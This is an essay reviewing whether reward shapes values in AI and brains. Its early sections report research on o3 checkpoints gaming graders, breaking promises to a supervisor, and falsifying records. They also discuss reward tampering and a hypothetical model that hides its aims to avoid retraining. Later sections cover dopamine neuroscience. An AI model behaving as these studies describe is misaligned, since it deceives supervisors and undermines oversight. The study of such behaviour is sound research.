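Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what models believed about the grader and watched what they did. The team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote thousands of fake documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained a model further on them. In one set, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. The researchers train one copy of the model on each set, and the measure is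 the difference between the copies:

gap = rate of double quotes when the grader wants them − rate when the leadership wants them

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the user's. The user's opposing preference is needed because a helpful model told only that graders like double quotes might infer that users like them too.

The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it mostly identified the right party. It did worst with the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four tests.

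They then applied it to four o3 checkpoints. On average across 14 coding tests, the late checkpoint sided with the grader more than the early one did, whether the grader conflicted with users, the leadership or European law. Choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

In another experiment, the model could finish a task only by promising a supervisor never to use a certain tool and then using it anyway. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

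| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke promises at a rate close to 87 per cent before it saw any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to do this. It mostly stopped when it came to believe that the grader wanted honesty.

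These results come from a single training run of an older model, on mostly short tasks, and the trend was weaker in some tests than in others. Later safety training also changed the model's behaviour greatly. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that, in a task that tempts the model to falsify records, bad actions fell from 95.2 per cent at the late checkpoint to 0.7 per cent in the released o3, and talk of oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. They couldn't yet tell whether the model had acquired better motives or had just stopped writing about the grader.

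Some evidence also comes from inside newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that unspoken reasoning about graders increased in its model Claude Fable 5 over training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is the same kind of evidence as the cheese channels, except that here the network represents the grader.

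### Reward, scores or habits?

A model might game its tests for at least three reasons. It could be pursuing the reward signal itself, pursuing whatever the grader scores well, or following habits that used to score well. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an AI safety essay, points out that very different motivations can do equally well in training, so high scores can't show which one a model has. Observations other than scores could show this.

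| What drives the model | It learns that the grader now rewards something else | It can raise its recorded reward without satisfying the grader |
|---|---|---|
| The reward signal | Changes what it does | Takes the chance |
| Whatever the grader scores well | Changes what it does | Does what the grader looks for instead |
| Habits that used to score well | Carries on as before | Carries on as before |

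Højmark and colleagues ran the test in the middle column. The documents described what the grader would reward but never showed a model acting on it, so narrow habits can't easily explain why the late checkpoint changed so much. They also tested models that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one of these, the average gap in favour of the grader on a point of coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. For another, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned the particular cheats, so the first model, at least, had probably learned something broader than a few tricks.

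In the small learner from the previous section, a thought present in every rewarded trial gains the most weight, which suggests why an agent might come to pursue reward. *The behavioral selection model* argues similarly that training strengthens a language model's general motive to score well in every unfamiliar task where the model lacks a suitable habit but can work out what would score well. If developers use only a few kinds of grader, though, a separate motive for each might be enough.

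A model could also please the grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Højmark's method can't distinguish this from pursuing approval for its own sake, but a test described in the essay might. In the test, developers credibly offer the model high reward for bad behaviour that they would obviously train away afterwards. A model that pursues reward should accept, while one that pursues lasting influence should refuse, to keep its aim hidden.

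### Does reward hacking refute Turner?

Before Højmark's study appeared, Turner argued that reward hacking doesn't show that reward is the target. He thinks the term conflates two behaviours. An AI system might try to increase the reward number for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that computes it, or it might find an unintended way to do well on the task as specified. He calls the latter *specification gaming*, and he thinks nearly all the reward hacking developers have observed is of this kind. He cites a 2024 Anthropic experiment that led a model step by step towards a chance to rewrite its reward function. The model did so in well under 1 per cent of some 33,000 trials.

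Turner also warns against taking a model's words at face value. A model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" could loosely mean "to do well", could be imitating what people write about AI, or could be seeking reward as a step towards some other goal. He thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reward training won't produce it spontaneously. He would count himself wrong if a model that nobody had told to maximise reward interfered with its reward signal to get a higher one, rather than completing the task, in more than 70 per cent of cases across varied tasks.

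His distinction is real, and none of the results above meets that standard. But critics answer that it matters little outside the rare situations where a model can change the reward number itself. A student who learns only what the examiner will mark doesn't care about chemistry, even if she would never think of breaking into the school office to change her grade. Likewise, a model hardly values honesty if it keeps its promises only when it predicts that the grader will reward honesty.

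The critics seem right on the point that matters for the content claim. The strict version of the claim still holds, because the grader's approval is something in the world, as cheese is. But approval is about as close to reward as anything in the world can be, and a model that follows it will drop whatever the grader stops scoring. This fits Turner's account of how reward works fairly well, since that account implies that training can strengthen thoughts about reward in a learner that already has them. It fits less well with his reassuring conclusion that such learners mostly come to care about other things.

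### How far this carries over to brains

A baby has not been trained on text about reward, so in that respect he is more like the maze network than like o3. He has years of rewards for juice, faces and games before he can think about reward. A language model learns the concept of reward before it receives any rewards, and on Turner's account this order is the most likely to produce reward-seeking.

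The source of the reward also differs. A model's reward comes from an outside grader whose preferences the model can reason about, whereas people can't reason about their own reward circuits in that way. The closest human equivalent to o3's grader is probably a teacher or parent, and children do learn to work for marks and praise. So the o3 results are better evidence that a learner can come to value approval than that it can come to value its own reward signal.

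Some language models also lack a critic, a learned value function that brains may have. The CoinRun agents had one because they were trained with PPO. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) describes newer methods, such as GRPO, that drop the critic because it can be resource-intensive and unstable to train. If a model trained this way follows its grader, the tendency must lie in its policy. Such models therefore can't be used to test Herd's version of the thesis, which is about the critic.

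## Does dopamine carry the signal that trains learned values?

In an artificial agent, the rule that turns reward into learning is a few lines of code. If reward also trains people's values, some signal in the brain must do the same job, changing learned structure without itself being what the person wants. The main candidate is dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons release to influence others. Many of these neurons are in the ventral tegmental area, a small part of the midbrain, and send fibres to the striatum, which selects between competing behaviours in the lamprey.

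The leading theory holds that short bursts of dopamine carry the reward prediction error, the correction to a forecast (δ in the worked example), though people often talk about dopamine as if it were pleasure or the reward itself. Evidence for this theory bears mostly on the storage claim. It bears less on content and origin, and not at all on authority, because recordings from neurons can't show which of a person's desires deserve respect.

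### From the juice to the light

Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague set out the theory in 1997, using recordings from monkeys learning that a flash of light meant a bit of apple or juice. At first the dopamine neurons did not respond to the light and fired when the juice came, according to The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*. After training, they fired at the light instead. If the juice then did not come, their firing dipped.

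The update rule produces the same pattern. Suppose the juice is worth 1, γ is 1, and the light comes without warning.

| Event | Error before training | Error after training |
|---|---|---|
| Light comes on | 0 | 1 |
| Juice arrives | 1 | 0 |
| Juice fails to arrive | 0 | −1 |

In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) say that 55 to 80 per cent of the neurons in those experiments fitted the prediction-error theory. Most of the neurons neither responded to every drop of juice, expected or not, as a reward signal would, nor stayed highly active from the light until the juice, as a value signal would. Dudhabhate and Costa call the resemblance between dopamine and prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but they think the theory may need replacing.

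It is tempting to conclude that the monkey can't be after the signal, because the signal disappears once the juice is expected. But it only moves. The errors in a trial add up to 1 before training and to 1 afterwards, so an animal that wanted as much δ as possible would still work for juice. More generally, every value estimate except the first cancels out of the sum:

δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … − V(s₀)

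When an animal chooses, its value estimate for the starting state, V(s₀), is already fixed. As long as its estimates don't change, the plan that produces the most total prediction error also produces the most reward. The recordings can therefore support the storage claim, but they don't show whether the monkey wants reward or prediction error.

### What happens when researchers supply the signal

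Dopamine could rise and fall with prediction errors without causing learning. To test whether it causes learning, researchers use *optogenetics*, in which they make chosen neurons sensitive to light, then switch them on or off with a laser.

The standard test relies on *blocking*, which Leon Kamin discovered in rats. Once a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, adding a lamp to the tone teaches it little about the lamp. The rat already expects the food, so there is no prediction error to learn from. If dopamine carries that error, a burst of dopamine when the food arrives should make the rat learn about the lamp. In 2013 Steinberg and colleagues triggered such bursts in rats, and the rats learned about the added cue. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (2025), a review of the evidence, reports that the bursts also slowed the rats' loss of interest when water replaced sugar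 or when nothing came.

*Rewarding Value or Prediction Error* (Usypchuk, Maes and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with 15 rats. The rats first learned that cue A meant food. Then A appeared with either X or Y, again followed by food. The laser fired as the food arrived on trials with X, but between trials for Y. Later, when each cue appeared alone, the rats spent about 8 percentage points more of their time at the food port during X than during Y. They responded to X about as much as to a control cue that had not undergone blocking.

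Switching the neurons off has the opposite effect. *The learning primacy hypothesis* describes a 2016 experiment by Chang and colleagues in which switching off dopamine neurons at the time of reward changed rats' behaviour much as a disappointment would.

Yagishita and colleagues showed in 2014 how dopamine physically changes connections between neurons. They stimulated connections onto neurons in the striatum and released dopamine at different times. The tiny spines that receive the input grew only if the dopamine came within two seconds after the input. This is close to literal credit assignment, since dopamine strengthens the connections that were active just before it. But a single burst only affects connections active in those last two seconds, so the taste of pizza can't directly strengthen the thought, three hours earlier, of ringing a friend.

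*VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which dopamine stimulation was the only reward. Mice made repeated choices to get a burst of stimulation, which came with a sound, and they kept adjusting their choices as the task changed. Signals that tracked the value of each choice appeared in neurons of the striatum. This supports the storage claim, because a brief signal was enough to build structure that tracks the value of actions. But the mice were working for the signal, and according to the thesis, people mostly don't do that.

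### Surprise or worth?

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would work for brain stimulation, and the reason has been a puzzle since. The stimulation might be worth having, like food, in which case a rat pressing a lever for it is wireheading and likes what it gets. Or it might falsely signal that things have gone better than expected, which strengthens whatever the rat just did. The rat may then press simply because earlier presses were reinforced this way. Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025), in *Dopamine and learning*, ask whether the midbrain's teaching signal conveys "surprise or worth".

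Usypchuk and colleagues designed a second experiment to distinguish these two possibilities. This time the laser fired with the food in both phases. Cue A appeared alone in the first phase and together with cue X in the second. Suppose food is worth 1, the stimulation adds 1, and the values of cues that appear together add up. If stimulation works like a reward, A's value climbs to 2 in the first phase. When X is added, the rat expects 2 and gets 2, so it learns nothing about X. But if stimulation sets the error to 1 whatever the rat expects, there is an error on every trial, so X gains value too.

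X gained value. The experiment divided 36 rats into four groups. Rats that received stimulation with the food in both phases responded to X as much as to the control cue. Rats in the other three groups, which received either light that had no effect or stimulation at other times, responded less to X.

The researchers' claim that this settles the issue is too strong. Their key result is that one group showed no difference, but the margin of uncertainty is about 8 percentage points either way, as large as the whole effect in their first experiment. Their reasoning also holds only if the stimulation overrides the brain's own subtraction. If the brain learned to expect the burst and offset it with an equal dip, the error with X would be 0, as it would be if the burst were a reward.

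Still, the result favours surprise, and Piquet and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They write that dopamine does "not simply" change how valuable a reward seems, so it may do that as well as signal surprise. Usypchuk and colleagues also allow for both roles. They note that stimulation seems to act as something worth having when animals can work for it, and that some dopamine neurons might signal rewards while others signal errors.

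### A circuit that subtracts

Computing a prediction error requires a subtraction, and for decades nobody knew how the brain performed it. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, traces the subtraction to a loop of two types of neuron.

They gave five mice an odour followed, on 75 per cent of trials, by laser-driven dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a region of the striatum. A second odour led to nothing. With training, dopamine began to rise at the first odour and to dip when the stimulation didn't come. In other mice, the team monitored the region's *D1 neurons*, which have the D1 type of dopamine receptor. These neurons responded more and more strongly to the first odour but not to the dopamine itself, as neurons that encode a value estimate should.

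The researchers then started from the other end of the loop, activating D1 neurons in untrained mice at a steady rate for a few seconds. Dopamine jumped at the start, fell below its baseline, and dipped further when the stimulation stopped. This pattern roughly matches the result of subtracting the value a moment ago from the current value, and the mice had not had to learn this response.

The loop also seems to matter for natural rewards. When the team used a drug to silence the region in mice that had learned to expect water, the dopamine response to expected water rose sharply, but the response to water that came without warning didn't change. This would happen if the drug had removed the expectation, so that the water surprised the mice again.

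This is the best physical evidence so far for the separation that the storage claim requires, with one set of cells carrying the estimate and another carrying the correction. However, the learned dopamine responses were only about 5 per cent as large as the response to unexpected water. In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026), Kauê Costa, a neuroscientist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, also cautions that the experiment didn't test whether the stimulation changed the mice's choices, though their faces showed that they had learned something.

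Usypchuk's argument also assumes that stimulation can't become expected, but the learned dip shows that it did in Campbell's mice, at least a little. This probably weakens the argument only slightly, because the two teams stimulated different places in different species and a dip that small would cancel little of a burst.

This loop also discounts future rewards so steeply that it is hard to see how it could train human values without help. Campbell and colleagues estimate γ at 0.53 per second, so a reward ten seconds away would have less than 0.2 per cent of its full value. Another team's estimate was about 0.9, which would leave 35 per cent after ten seconds but less than 0.2 per cent after a minute. Splitting the wait into steps doesn't help, because the discounts multiply. On a Tuesday, a girl with only this loop would put almost no value on Saturday's visit to her grandmother. She would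 need some other way to value it in advance, most obviously by imagining it.

A value estimate can apparently form when the only thing to predict is the training signal. Campbell's mice received no juice, and the researchers describe the D1 response as a prediction of upcoming dopamine stimulation. So the loop also doesn't show that learned values are about things in the world.

None of these experiments address where reward comes from. A researcher triggers the dopamine bursts with a laser, so the mouse's brain doesn't have to work out how good anything is. Nathaniel Daw, a computational neuroscientist at Princeton, praised the study but told Mesa that it remains unclear how the brain determines a reward's value. The circuit helps explain how one V is subtracted from another in the equation for δ, but it doesn't explain r.

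Shard theory assumes that r comes from simple inborn circuits. Work on songbirds suggests that these circuits do more than assign a fixed reward to each stimulus. Jesse Goldberg and colleagues found that when a potential mate answers a male's song, his dopamine neurons stop responding to water and respond to her call. Evolution might have built in that switch too, but then the inborn circuits would have to recognise quite a lot about the situation.

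### Forecasts or causes?

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, reject the prediction-error theory. They propose that animals learn mainly by looking back. When something good happens, an animal searches its memory for whatever came before it more often than chance would explain, then uses what it finds to make predictions. In their model, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations, pronounced "anchor"), dopamine marks an event as important enough that the animal should learn its cause.

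The two theories make the same predictions about most classic experiments, so Jeong and colleagues ran 11 tests for which their predictions differ. In one, untrained mice got drops of sugar water at random intervals averaging about 12 seconds. The prediction-error theory predicts that the dopamine response should shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place, but it grew in every mouse. In another test, the researchers stopped giving sugar after a cue that had always predicted it. The mice soon stopped licking in anticipation, but the cue still triggered a dopamine response.

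This bears on how a value can outlast its reward. Unlike a temporal-difference estimate, the backward link from cake to kitchen in ANCCR changes only when there is cake, so a Saturday without cake doesn't weaken it. But the mice did stop licking, so whatever survived in their dopamine response wasn't enough to keep them trying.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, answered with an experiment whose results ANCCR explains poorly. Mice learned that odour A led to water 75 per cent of the time. Two groups then started getting extra water on trials without odour A, either unannounced or, in the second group, after a new odour. In both groups, half of all the water now followed odour A, so a mouse that only looked back from the water to what came before it should treat odour A the same way in either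 group.

When the extra water came unannounced, the mice licked less in response to odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell. When another odour announced the extra water, licking stayed the same and the dopamine response fell much less. Forward-looking learning can explain this, because the error at odour A is the value of the odour minus the value of the moment before it. As a simplified example, if odour A is worth 0.75 and waiting is worth nothing, the error is 0.75. If free water might come at any time and this raises the value of waiting to 0.5, the error falls to 0.25. When another odour announces the extra water, the mouse has less reason to expect water while it waits, so the error falls less.

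Some versions of temporal-difference learning fail this test, though. A version that doesn't represent the time between trials predicts no change in either group, and one with a perfect clock predicts a fall in both. Qian and colleagues needed a version with a suitable representation of the waiting period. Neural networks they trained by temporal-difference learning developed a similar representation without being given one.

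The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories* bases much of its case for ANCCR on this flexibility. It argues that different experiments require different versions of the prediction-error theory, and that no result can refute the theory if each success counts for the whole family while each failure counts only against one version. The complaint is fair, but ANCCR also has trouble explaining specific results. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* describes a virtual reality experiment that suddenly moved mice closer to a reward or further away. Dopamine jumped when they moved closer and fell when they moved away, as expected if it tracks changes in value. Jeong's team says ANCCR reproduces this, but the essay's author examined the output of their code and disagrees.

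The prediction-error theory seems stronger, mostly because it explains the sudden moves and the dips without special assumptions. Which theory is right doesn't matter very much for the thesis about human values, because in both, experience with rewards builds lasting structure that guides what the animal does later. If ANCCR is right, that would mainly weaken Herd's version of the thesis, because the brain's main learned record would be a map of what causes what, and the forecast of reward would be derived from that map.

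### Learning rates and movement

Most tests of the prediction-error theory use animals that already know the task. Luke Coddington and Joshua Dudman, neuroscientists at the Janelia Research Campus, watched mice learn a task from scratch. They concluded that the mice were adjusting their policies directly, and that dopamine set how much they learned each time. In the small policy learner from earlier, dopamine would correspond to the learning rate α, not to an error in predicting reward.

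To support the learning-rate account, Coddington points out that dopamine still responds noticeably to rewards that a trained animal fully expects. A prediction error should be zero by then, but a learning rate can be small and still above zero. Joe Paton, who directs the Champalimaud Neuroscience Programme in Lisbon, told The Transmitter that both accounts could be right in different parts of the brain. If Coddington and Dudman are right about the parts that matter for motivation, the storage claim still holds, but the structure is in the actor. That would fit Turner's argument, which was about policies, better than Herd's.

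A more radical proposal is that driving learning isn't dopamine's main role. In *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*, Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) held mice's heads still and used force sensors to measure movements too subtle to see. They argue that the dopamine activity usually interpreted as prediction error may instead regulate the animal's performance at that moment. If so, some of the best-known evidence for a training signal is evidence about effort or movement.

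The blocking experiments are difficult to explain this way. In Usypchuk's test, the rats responded more to X in a later phase, after the laser stimulation had ended. If the burst had only made them move at the time, it would not have changed their later responses. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* adds that stimulating dopamine neurons often affects movement only on some trials, while the evidence that it changes connections is strong.

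Dopamine could both teach and push, and Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, conclude from data and modelling that it does. This may look like trouble for the storage claim, because the training signal would then help to drive choice directly. But when a cue comes on without warning, the size of the burst depends on the cue's learned value. The push would come from what the animal has learned, with dopamine as the messenger. (A related proposal, that dopamine makes cues "wanted" whether or not the animal will like the outcome, raises harder problems for the thesis and belongs with the evidence on motivation.)

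### Errors about more than reward

Dopamine also seems to help animals learn things that have nothing to do with reward. Costa and colleagues, in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025), recorded dopamine while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another. Dopamine responded as if to errors in predicting the cues, even though no reward was involved. At the same recording sites, dopamine later signaled ordinary reward prediction errors. Earlier optogenetic experiments had found that dopamine activity was necessary and sufficient for this kind of learning.

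Dopamine neurons can also respond when a reward changes but its value does not. In *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, rats got drops of flavoured liquid, and their dopamine neurons fired both when an extra drop came and when only the flavour changed. If the neurons signalled only whether a reward was better or worse, they shouldn't respond to a change in flavour alone.

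These findings slightly support the content claim. If the training signal depends on which reward arrived as well as how good it was, it could train representations of a particular flavour, or perhaps a particular person, which would be harder with only a total score. But a rat can represent a flavour without wanting it for its own sake, and these rats never had to choose between the flavour and the reward signal.

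The origin claim loses more support. Shard theory treats prediction and reward as separate training signals. If dopamine carries both, its involvement in learning is no longer good evidence that reward was involved. If researchers found that a child needed dopamine to become attached to her grandmother, dopamine might have attached value to the grandmother, or it might have helped the child learn to recognize her grandmother's footsteps.

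Other dopamine neurons seem to specialise. Ben Engelhard, Ilana Witten, Daw and colleagues expected the ordinary theory to explain their recordings from mice in a virtual maze, but they found neurons that responded to visual cues, movements or cognitive demands. Elsewhere in the striatum, dopamine helps mice learn to avoid threats, or carries *action prediction errors*. Greenstreet, Vergara and colleagues (2025) separate these errors from value altogether in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*.

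Witten, Daw and their colleagues proposed a feature-specific model to explain the maze results. Each neuron still computes an error in predicting reward, but it receives information about only a few features of the world, such as the left wall of the maze or the mouse's speed. Together, the neurons can produce the full error. Dudman objects that the model matches the general pattern of the data but not the numbers.

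The feature-specific model only loosely resembles a brain full of shards. It divides the information used to predict reward among neurons, whereas each shard is supposed to have its own goal. A neuron that receives information only about the left wall still helps predict reward and has no separate goal involving walls.

### What would be left of the thesis under each theory?

For the storage, content and origin claims, the theories compare roughly as follows.

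| What dopamine does | Storage claim | Content claim | Origin claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries reward prediction errors | Survives, with learned values in a critic | Survives, but untested | Survives for simple rewards |
| Marks events whose causes are worth learning (ANCCR) | Survives, with a learned map of causes | Survives, but untested | Survives, since rewards start the search for causes |
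| Sets the learning rate for policies | Survives, with the structure in the actor | Survives, but untested | Survives |
| Drives performance and doesn't teach | Weakens, because it loses its main causal evidence | Survives, but untested | Weakens for the same reason |
| Both teaches and drives performance | Survives | Survives, but untested | Survives |
| Carries errors about neutral events too | Survives | Survives, with slight support | Weakens, because dopamine is no longer a sign of reward |
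| Carries feature-specific errors about reward | Survives, with the estimate spread over many inputs | Survives, but untested | Survives |

No theory rules out any of the three claims, partly because the experiments barely constrain the content claim. Almost any account of dopamine fits both an animal that wants juice and one that wants juice's effect on its brain.

### Do alignment writers read too much into dopamine?

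Much of this evidence comes from thirsty or hungry rodents waiting a few seconds for a drink or a pellet. Whether that is too little evidence for alignment writers' theory of human values depends on which of their statements is being assessed.

Turner's claim that reward "chisels" cognition requires only that reward changes the circuits that later guide behaviour. Prediction errors, backward searches for causes and learning rates would all change these circuits, and the changes in connections don't depend on temporal-difference learning being correct. His account of credit assignment also requires that reward strengthens what was active shortly before. The two-second window supports this for individual connections, but it doesn't show that the brain strengthens whole thoughts, such as the idea of meeting friends for pizza.

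Pope and Turner assume that reward alters the cortex, which goes further than the causal experiments here, since those mostly concern the striatum. *The learning primacy hypothesis* describes an older finding in rats that rewarding brain stimulation strengthens connections from the cortex to the striatum. This would be enough for a concept in the cortex to gain influence over behaviour, much as shards are supposed to do when they bid. But it would leave the concept itself unchanged, which is a smaller effect than "altering the cortex" implies.

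Herd's version depends on the theory much more. If the critic holds people's values, then the brain must have a critic, it must learn from something like prediction errors, and its estimates must govern choice. The first two have good support in rodents. For the third, an animal's choices might depend more on an actor. Herd also needs the same system to put a value on freedom or honesty, which no experiment on odours and water can test. That is a large extrapolation, though he makes it openly. (Dopamine drugs and brain imaging offer some evidence from people, which comes up later.)

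Dopamine's role in learning doesn't establish whether people want reward. The prediction-error theory describes how estimates of reward change, and a creature that wanted to maximise reward would also need accurate estimates. Rats will work for dopamine stimulation, but this doesn't prove that they want it, because an artificial burst can strengthen lever-pressing whether or not the rat wants the burst. To find out what an animal wants, researchers have to change an outcome's value to the animal and see whether it still works for that outcome.

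## Are learned values held in a critic or in habits of action?

The learned structure that guides a person's choices could be a critic's estimates or an actor's tendencies. The two differ in how quickly the person's values could change and how closely they would follow reward.

In Herd's version of the thesis, the ten-year-old goes to her grandmother's because her critic gives the thought of the kitchen a high estimate, and she would stop going if that estimate fell far enough. In shard theory, she goes because past rewards have strengthened an influence on her decisions, and her brain doesn't need to estimate how good the kitchen is.

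### A critic for thoughts

Byrnes gives a more detailed version of the critic view. In *Valence series 1. Introduction*, he divides the brain into a part that produces thoughts and a part that evaluates each one with a single number, which he calls *valence*. Suppose someone thinks, "I could open the window right now." If the valence is positive, the thought stays and the person may well get up. If it is negative, the brain drops the thought and tries another. Byrnes compares this to a bacterium that either keeps swimming the same way or tumbles and heads in a random new direction.

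Valence belongs to thoughts rather than activities, so the same plan can have different valences depending on how a person thinks about it. In Byrnes's example, going to the gym appeals to someone thinking about a New Year's resolution but not to someone thinking about how loud and cold the gym is. In *Valence series 2. Valence & Normativity*, he proposes that the learned part of a thought's valence is roughly a weighted average over the pieces of the thought. Suppose the resolution counts for +4 and the noise and cold for −3. A thought that gives the resolution three quarters of the weight scores 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 3 = 2.25, so the person goes. If the weights are reversed, the score is −1.25 and the person stays at home. A critic can therefore produce the kind of context-dependence that shard theory emphasises.

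Valence has two sources. One is a learned guess, based on the valence of similar past thoughts. The other is innate circuitry, which Byrnes places mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. These circuits can override the guess, as when a hungry person bites into good food, and the guess then moves towards the valence they set. When the circuits don't override the guess, it serves as the valence.

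In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes adds that the brain probably has dozens of learned predictors, which he elsewhere calls *thought assessors*. Each predicts one bodily consequence of a plan, such as salivating, tensing up or cringing. Innate circuits then combine the predictions. If one assessor predicts that a plan will lead to a lot of food, the circuits add points if the person is hungry and subtract points if the person is too full. This qualifies the storage claim, because innate circuits would help make the choice as well as train the structure behind it.

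Byrnes calls the results desires and keeps the word "values" for what people say when asked. He points out that a smoker who announces that he will quit is mostly thinking about the announcement and how it will sound. The prospect of the next cigarette has little effect on that thought, but a large effect on what he thinks after dinner. A critic could therefore produce both his stated values and the behaviour that contradicts them.

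### The argument about heroin

A commenter on *Human preferences as RL critic values* objected that heroin would excite his reward system, but it would be wrong to say he prefers it. He concluded that his dislike of heroin, learned over his life, must be in the actor. Someone who studied only his reward circuitry would find that it responded strongly to heroin and miss that he doesn't value it. He added that if he became an addict, that change would be in the actor too.

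Herd replied that the critic is very much involved in the refusal. He thinks about living like the characters in *Trainspotting*, a story about heroin addicts, and his critic gives that life a very low value. He then roughly adds up the values, so if the drug scores +10 and the life that follows scores −30, the total is −20 and he refuses. If he doesn't think of the consequences, only the +10 counts.

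Part of this disagreement is about words. The commenter sometimes uses "critic" for the circuitry that would respond if he took the drug, which is closer to the reward signal, while Herd uses it for a learned estimate of value. The two can differ in someone who has never tried heroin but has heard what it does to people. They can put a very low value on the plan to take it even though their reward system would respond strongly to the drug.

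There is still a factual question about what produces the refusal, and the two answers predict different behaviour.

| Change in the situation | The critic's estimate decides | A trained tendency decides |
|---|---|---|
| He comes to believe that a new form of the drug is harmless | Becomes willing quickly | Still refuses at first |
| He is drunk and doesn't think about the consequences | Is more likely to accept | Refuses a familiar kind of offer as usual |
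| The offer looks unlike any he has refused before | Refuses if he foresees the same consequences | May accept, because nothing triggers the refusal |

Hospital patients often accept morphine, a closely related drug, but this doesn't settle the question, because a hospital changes both the consequences and the setting.

Herd accepts that the critic may play no part in a habit, at least until the action is over. He thinks both the actor and the critic would store a dislike of heroin, with the critic probably updating faster. He still sees the critic as in charge because it trained the actor. The commenter compares the critic's signals to a trail of breadcrumbs that leads a child towards useful habits of mind but isn't what the adult ends up valuing.

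Another commenter worried about wireheading. If the critic can attach value to an idea such as freedom, a person might get that value just by thinking about freedom. Herd answers that the critic learns from real consequences. Someone who spends the afternoon daydreaming about fresh meat will be very hungry by evening, so the critic learns to distinguish imagining a meal from getting one. He applies the same reasoning to someone who spends months arguing online about freedom and ends up with no job or money. That person might come to value both the arguing and the idea of freedom less.

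### The pull back towards reward

This answer creates a problem for Herd's own thesis. If love of freedom is a critic's estimate, it should last only as long as freedom leads to reward.

Suppose the girl's estimate of the kitchen is 1, but a visit now brings a reward of only 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, each visit closes a tenth of the gap between them:

gap after n visits = 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ

After 20 Saturdays, the gap is about 0.1 and little is left of her estimate beyond the reward itself.

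Byrnes sums up this pressure as "The river wants to flow into the sea" in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). He is mainly worried about AI systems that learn as brains do. Their desires might come to match a reward function so closely that the systems exploit its mistakes.

He doesn't conclude that such a learner must plan to get reward. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he imagines a planner called DEDRA and a demon that edits her desires. If DEDRA assigns an outcome a desirability of 10 and it brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers the desirability of whatever she was thinking about at the time. The demon is a simple learning rule, with no understanding of the world or of what her desires mean.

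DEDRA can plan for candy or friendship without thinking about reward. But she and the demon together form a reward-maximising system, because the demon keeps adjusting her desires to fit the reward. So the content claim could be true of the planner while the milder form of the rival view is true of the whole system.

DEDRA could also come to want reward itself, if she was thinking about reward when an unexpected one arrived. Byrnes thinks this desire may stay weak because of a principle he calls "finders keepers". A child first learns that candy predicts a reward. Later she learns that certain signals in her brain predict it too, but by then the candy already leads her to expect the reward, so there is no prediction error to give those signals value. He relates this to the blocking effect in rats.

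In the earlier example, the learner had no critic, and the thought of reward gained weight from juice, pizza and cake in turn. Finders keepers can change that result. Suppose a critic predicts reward by adding the values of everything in mind, and each of those values rises by half the prediction error. The result then depends on when the thought of reward first appears.

| Order of learning | Juice | Pizza | Cake | Thought of reward |
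|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critic fully learns each food before the thought appears | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The thought accompanies one first trial with each food | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.88 |

A critic therefore protects the desires a child forms before she can think about reward, as long as they keep predicting reward well. It protects later desires much less. If a teenager already values the thought "this will be fun", that thought will get some of the credit for her first enjoyable guitar lesson.

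Byrnes also notes that credit may go mainly to whatever comes just before a reward, in which case the reward signal itself arrives too late to get much credit. Overall, he expects people to have a weak drive for reward alongside their other desires.

### Where the pull is weak

The pull depends on experience. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to get addicted, so he never gets the reward that might raise his low opinion of smoking. This also helps Herd answer the commenter, because a critic's estimate of heroin can stay low indefinitely in someone who never takes it.

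People protect some desires more than others. Byrnes says he wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. Someone who foresees such a change can try to avoid its cause, as Turner's robot can with its reward button.

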